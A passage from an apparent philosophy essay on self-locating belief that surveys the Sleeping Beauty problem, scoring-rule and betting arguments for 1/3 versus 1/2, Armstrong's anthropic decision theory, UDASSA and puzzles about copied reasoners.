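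A reasoner with a universal prior needs that longer list from the start because it predicts its own next digit. A program that simulates the whole world can predict what the reasoner will see only if it also picks out one observer and prints what that observer receives.

It is unclear whether "Which one am I?" has a single answer while the two machines receive the same input. The reasoner is in one city if it is a machine, but in both if it is the program. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that "I expect to see" is hard to separate from "I expect someone exactly identical to me to see". With two copies in a known world, this matters little because credences of 1/2 suit both readings. It matters more when the number of copies depends on something else the reasoner wants to know.

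### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

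Elga argues for 1/3:

1. On waking, Beauty knows that she is in one of three situations: heads on Monday, tails on Monday, or tails on Tuesday.
2. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, because the two wakings feel exactly alike. So she should give equal credence to the two tails situations.
3. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So heads on Monday and tails on Monday should also get equal credence.
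4. All three situations therefore get 1/3, and only one of them is a heads situation.

Frequencies point the same way. A thousand runs of the experiment would have about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails.

The result is odd because Beauty had a credence of 1/2 on Sunday and knew then that she would wake up. On Monday she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world, and nobody has given her the drug yet. Elga attributes the change to her credence in heads now depending on what day it is. It is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and she is two-thirds confident that it is Monday, so the weighted average is 1/3.

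In 2001 Lewis replied that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, and that Beauty has none. On his view her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each tails situation. But if somebody tells her that it is Monday, she must rule out the Tuesday situation, and her credence in heads rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4, or 2/3. She would have this credence even if the coin hadn't been tossed yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2 before and after she hears the news, so they have to say that Bayes' rule doesn't apply here.

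Intuitively, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and 1/2 when she learns it is Monday, and Bayes' rule should connect the two. Armstrong notes that these three intuitions are incompatible, so every position has to give one up.

### Adding errors or averaging them

One can instead look for the most accurate credence. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, measure inaccuracy by squared error. Let *p* be Beauty's credence in heads, which must be the same at every waking because she can't tell the wakings apart. Her error is (1 − *p*)² if the coin landed heads and *p*² if it landed tails.

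After tails, she makes the error twice. If we add up the errors over all her wakings, the expected total is:

½(1 − *p*)² + ½(*p*² + *p*²) = ½(1 − *p*)² + *p*²

The slope of this expression is 3*p* − 1, so it is lowest at *p* = 1/3. If we instead average the errors within each run, the two tails errors count as one:

½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*²

Here the slope is 2*p* − 1, and the lowest point is at *p* = 1/2.

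| Credence in heads | Expected error, added over wakings | Expected error, averaged within each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Log loss gives the same two answers. Adding up the errors counts a mistake after tails twice, as if the coin landed tails twice as often as heads. Under any score that rewards honest forecasts, the best answer is then 1/3.

Even "average" can mean more than one thing. Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment twice without knowing which run she is in, and we average over all her wakings in both runs. Her best credence in heads is then the expected share of wakings that follow heads. That share is 1 if both coins land heads (probability 1/4), 1/3 if they differ (probability 1/2) and 0 if both land tails (probability 1/4), so the expected share is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. As the number of runs grows, the answer approaches 1/3.

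Kierland and Monton consider it permissible for Beauty to minimize either the total error of her opinions or the average error. Minimizing the total makes sense if she wants all her opinions to be accurate. If she cares only about the opinion she has now, she can use the average to estimate its error, since she doesn't know which waking this is. The two sides agree about the coin, the drug and the number of wakings, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

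### Deciding without a credence

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool here, because the usual reasons for having a particular credence no longer single one out. Frequencies depend on whether one counts wakings or runs of the experiment. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "1/2" expects to be wrong half the time, but that could mean half the forecasts or half the runs. Arguments from guaranteed betting losses need an assumption about how much each copy values the money that the other copies win.

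Keeping a record wouldn't help. Suppose a reasoner remembers everything, and whenever a fair coin lands tails, somebody duplicates every existing copy of it. Most runs of 100 tosses have about 50 tails, and every copy in those runs has a log with about 50. But runs with more tails contain far more copies, so most copies across all possible runs have logs with about 67. A log with 50 tails would surprise a reasoner that counted copies, but it wouldn't show that counting copies was wrong, because some copies would have such logs either way.

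Armstrong therefore asks what Beauty should *do*. At each waking, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays £*x* each time, she loses £*x* after heads and gains £(1 − *x*) twice after tails. If she wants the largest total across her wakings, her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, which is positive for any price below £2/3. If she wants the highest average per waking, her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and she should pay up to £1/2. She can work this out and commit to it on Sunday, using only the coin's ordinary probability, her own values and the fact that she will choose the same way at each waking.

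Caring about other people also changes the most Beauty will pay. If she averages over everyone's gains and there is one other person in the world, her limit is £4/7. With ten others it is about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows.

People can be selfish in two ways. Suppose that instead of a sleeper, there is a machine that creates one of two possible people after heads, with equal chances, and both after tails. If one of them cares only about their own body, losses in a heads world where only the other person exists don't matter to them, so they should pay up to £2/3. If they care about whoever has their mind, all the heads losses matter, so they should pay only up to £1/2.

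We can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets either. If her credence in heads is 1/2 and she takes into account that she would also buy a coupon at any other waking, she should pay up to £2/3. She should pay the same if her credence in heads is 1/3 and she considers only the coupon in front of her. But if her credence is 1/3 and she considers both purchases, she counts the second waking twice and will pay up to 80p. At 75p, she loses an average of 12.5p per run.

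Armstrong calls the general method anthropic decision theory. It also covers agents that aren't identical, as long as they can adopt a belief about how their choices are linked and that belief comes true if they all hold it. If the agents' interests conflict, the theory still needs an agreed way to divide the gains.

He later came to think that anthropic probabilities do exist, but that the rival ones are answers to different questions. The share of all possible wakings that follow heads is 1/3, while the share of runs in which the coin lands heads is 1/2. In ordinary life there is one forecast per run, so nobody needs to say which share they mean. On this view, "What should Beauty's credence be?" is ill-defined until somebody says what to count, even for an ideal reasoner.

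The same ambiguity affects larger questions. Suppose a world has either 100 or 1,000 people, with equal probability, in numbered rooms, and you are in room 50. If you treat yourself as a random pick from the people in your world, being in room 50 is ten times likelier in the small world, so you should favour it by ten to one. The Doomsday argument applies this reasoning to our place in the order of human births, which implies that humanity is likely to end sooner than we thought. If you instead treat yourself as a random pick from all *possible* people, you should favour the large world by ten to one before you see your room number, merely because you exist. Seeing that you are in room 50 then makes the odds even, because each world has exactly one person in that room. Armstrong argues that if agents decide by policy, neither result is a paradox, and the Doomsday argument gives no extra reason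 to fear extinction.

### Whether there is one correct credence

An ideal reasoner who never forgets anything can still face the problem in Sleeping Beauty. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) treats Beauty as an otherwise ideal agent with a single limitation, but it also discusses Fred, who forgets nothing. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body, then rebuilds it on one moon if a coin lands heads, or on each of two moons if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up has to have some credence in heads, and must again choose between adding and averaging. A program that somebody might copy is in Fred's position, however much computing power it has.

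Schwarz thinks averaging is correct. If Fred added up the errors of his successors, he would go to bed with a credence of 1/2 in tails, knowing that he would wake with 2/3 and learn nothing unexpected in between. An ideal agent that knows it is ideal shouldn't disagree with its future self in this way. Adding also makes it matter whether accuracy scores are positive or negative. If they are positive, it would be better to split into many people with very inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with accurate ones.

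Kierland and Monton also favour 1/2 in a case where God duplicates Beauty and her whole planet if the coin lands tails. They hold that she has no epistemic reason to care about somebody else's errors. They also describe a hypothesis on which the world splits into a billion duplicates every second. A reasoner that counts copies multiplies the odds on this hypothesis by a billion each second, so even from odds of 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, it would be almost certain of it within twelve seconds. Frank Arntzenius, who counts copies, avoids this by giving the hypothesis a credence of exactly 0. Kierland and Monton think that unreasonable, because then even God's word could not persuade him.

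If they are right about both cases, the permissible answers depend on whether the two wakings belong to one person or to two. That question may have no settled answer for a program running on two machines.

Schwarz nevertheless accepts that Beauty's *evidence* supports 1/3. Her knowledge of the set-up supports the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday equally, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday. He thinks the long dispute comes from a deeper disagreement about rationality, between people who ask how beliefs should change over time and people who ask what the present evidence supports. The two questions usually have the same answer.

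Ackermans (2026) argues in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, the answer most published authors on the problem accept. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin lands. In the dream she has no evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. She also can't tell which day it is, so she assigns 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin result and day. When the researchers then wake her, she can rule out heads on Tuesday, and Bayes' rule gives heads 1/4 ÷ 3/4, or 1/3.

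This argument is strong against Lewis, who accepted Bayes' rule for news about the day, but weaker against the claim that the question is ambiguous. In the dream, Beauty spreads her credence over four situations. At most one waking follows from each, so there is nothing to average, and her expected error on waking is ¼(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*², which is lowest at 1/3. But if she chooses her waking credence on Sunday and averages within each run, the best choice is still 1/2. So the dream produces a single answer only if she judges from inside it. Ackermans could reply that this is how updating works, since a reasoner starts from the credences it has now. An ideal reasoner that updates at every moment would then agree with Elga whenever it had been conscious beforehand on both days. Fred's case has no such earlier moment, because if the coin lands heads, nobody is ever on the second moon.

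### Letting the shortest program decide

The universal prior seems to offer a way to settle the matter without choosing what to count. The wiki page *UDASSA* traces the idea to Wei Dai and says Paul Christiano reinvented it in 2011. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* describes a model in which conscious beings are patterns of information, and a pattern's weight is the chance that a randomly chosen program prints it.

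In the usual version, a program that prints an observer's experiences has one part that simulates a world and another that finds the observer in it. Each extra bit in either part halves the weight. Armstrong points out that the usual ways of counting observers fail in worlds with infinitely many of them, where weight can't be divided equally. This method can handle such worlds because observers that take more bits to locate get less weight, which keeps the total finite.

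Applied to Beauty, the method can give almost any answer up to 1/2. Suppose the heads world and the tails world take equally long programs to simulate. Everything then depends on how briefly the programming language can locate each waking. The table gives relative weights and considers only the shortest locating programs:

| What the language expresses briefly | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads |
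|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday's waking" and "Tuesday's waking", equally briefly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The same, but "Tuesday's waking" takes three more bits | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8/17 |
| The same, but "Tuesday's waking" takes three fewer bits | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1/10 |
| "The first waking" and "the last waking", equally briefly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last row, heads gets double weight because its only waking is both the first and the last. So a language that locates wakings by date gives Elga's answer, and one that locates them by order gives Lewis's.

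AI Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* calls the method universal because its odds differ from those of any other method of sampling observers by at most a factor that depends on the other method's complexity. This is dominance again, which is useful to a predictor with a long sequence to learn from. But Elga's odds and Lewis's odds differ only by a factor of two, or one bit, and Beauty has to answer before she gets any more evidence. If two copies have the same experiences forever, no evidence will correct the weights that the language gave them.

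The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined the view in 2021, also objects that the weights don't correspond to any difference between the observers. Suppose two identical copies wake in rooms 1 and 2, and locating the copy in room 1 takes two fewer bits. Each copy is then 80 per cent confident of being in room 1. Each will accept a bet that wins £1 in room 1 and loses £2 in room 2, because its expected gain is 40p, but together they lose £1 every time.

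A defender could answer that the weights measure how much an agent cares about each observer, not how likely it is to be one. The copies' losses then wouldn't be a mistake, since the agent would care less about the copy in room 2. But the prior would no longer represent a fact about which observer one is. Dai eventually gave up the view in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance and doesn't revise it on learning where it is. Armstrong describes his own theory as a version of the same idea. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recalls that the universal prior once seemed an elegant solution to the philosophy of science, until puzzles about copying and forgetting came up. Dai thinks nobody has fully solved these puzzles.

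### Whether a reasoner with a policy is confused

Suppose an ideal reasoner wakes in Beauty's position. It knows that 1/3 of the possible wakings follow heads, that half the runs have heads, and which coupons it should buy given what it values. If somebody asks for its credence in heads, it needs to ask how they will score the answer, because the scoring determines which number it should give.

This reasoner has enough computation, and its list includes all three situations. A calendar would tell it which day it is, but the dispute is about the right credence without one, so it doesn't lack evidence in the ordinary sense. If Armstrong is right, it has seen that the question is incomplete and has answered every completed version, so it isn't confused. It would be confused if it treated 1/3 and 1/2 as rival estimates of a single hidden quantity and tried to find out which was more accurate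 without first deciding how to count errors.

If Elga and Ackermans are right, the reasoner is making a mistake by declining to have a credence it ought to have. Logical omniscience alone might not reveal the mistake, because Elga's argument relies on giving equal credence to situations that feel the same, which is a principle about reasonable belief rather than a theorem. The reasoner would be wrong about what rationality requires, but it would still understand the coin, the drug and the days, and lose nothing on the coupons.

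People who are about to be copied want to know what *they* will see next, and a policy leaves that open. In Dai's example, a person is copied once, and then the copy is copied. The person's chance of ending up as the original is 1/2 if they follow each split in turn, but 1/3 if they count the final bodies. A reasoner that cares equally about all three can plan for them without choosing between these figures, but a selfish reasoner can't, because it has to decide which of the three count as itself, and no further fact about the bodies settles that.
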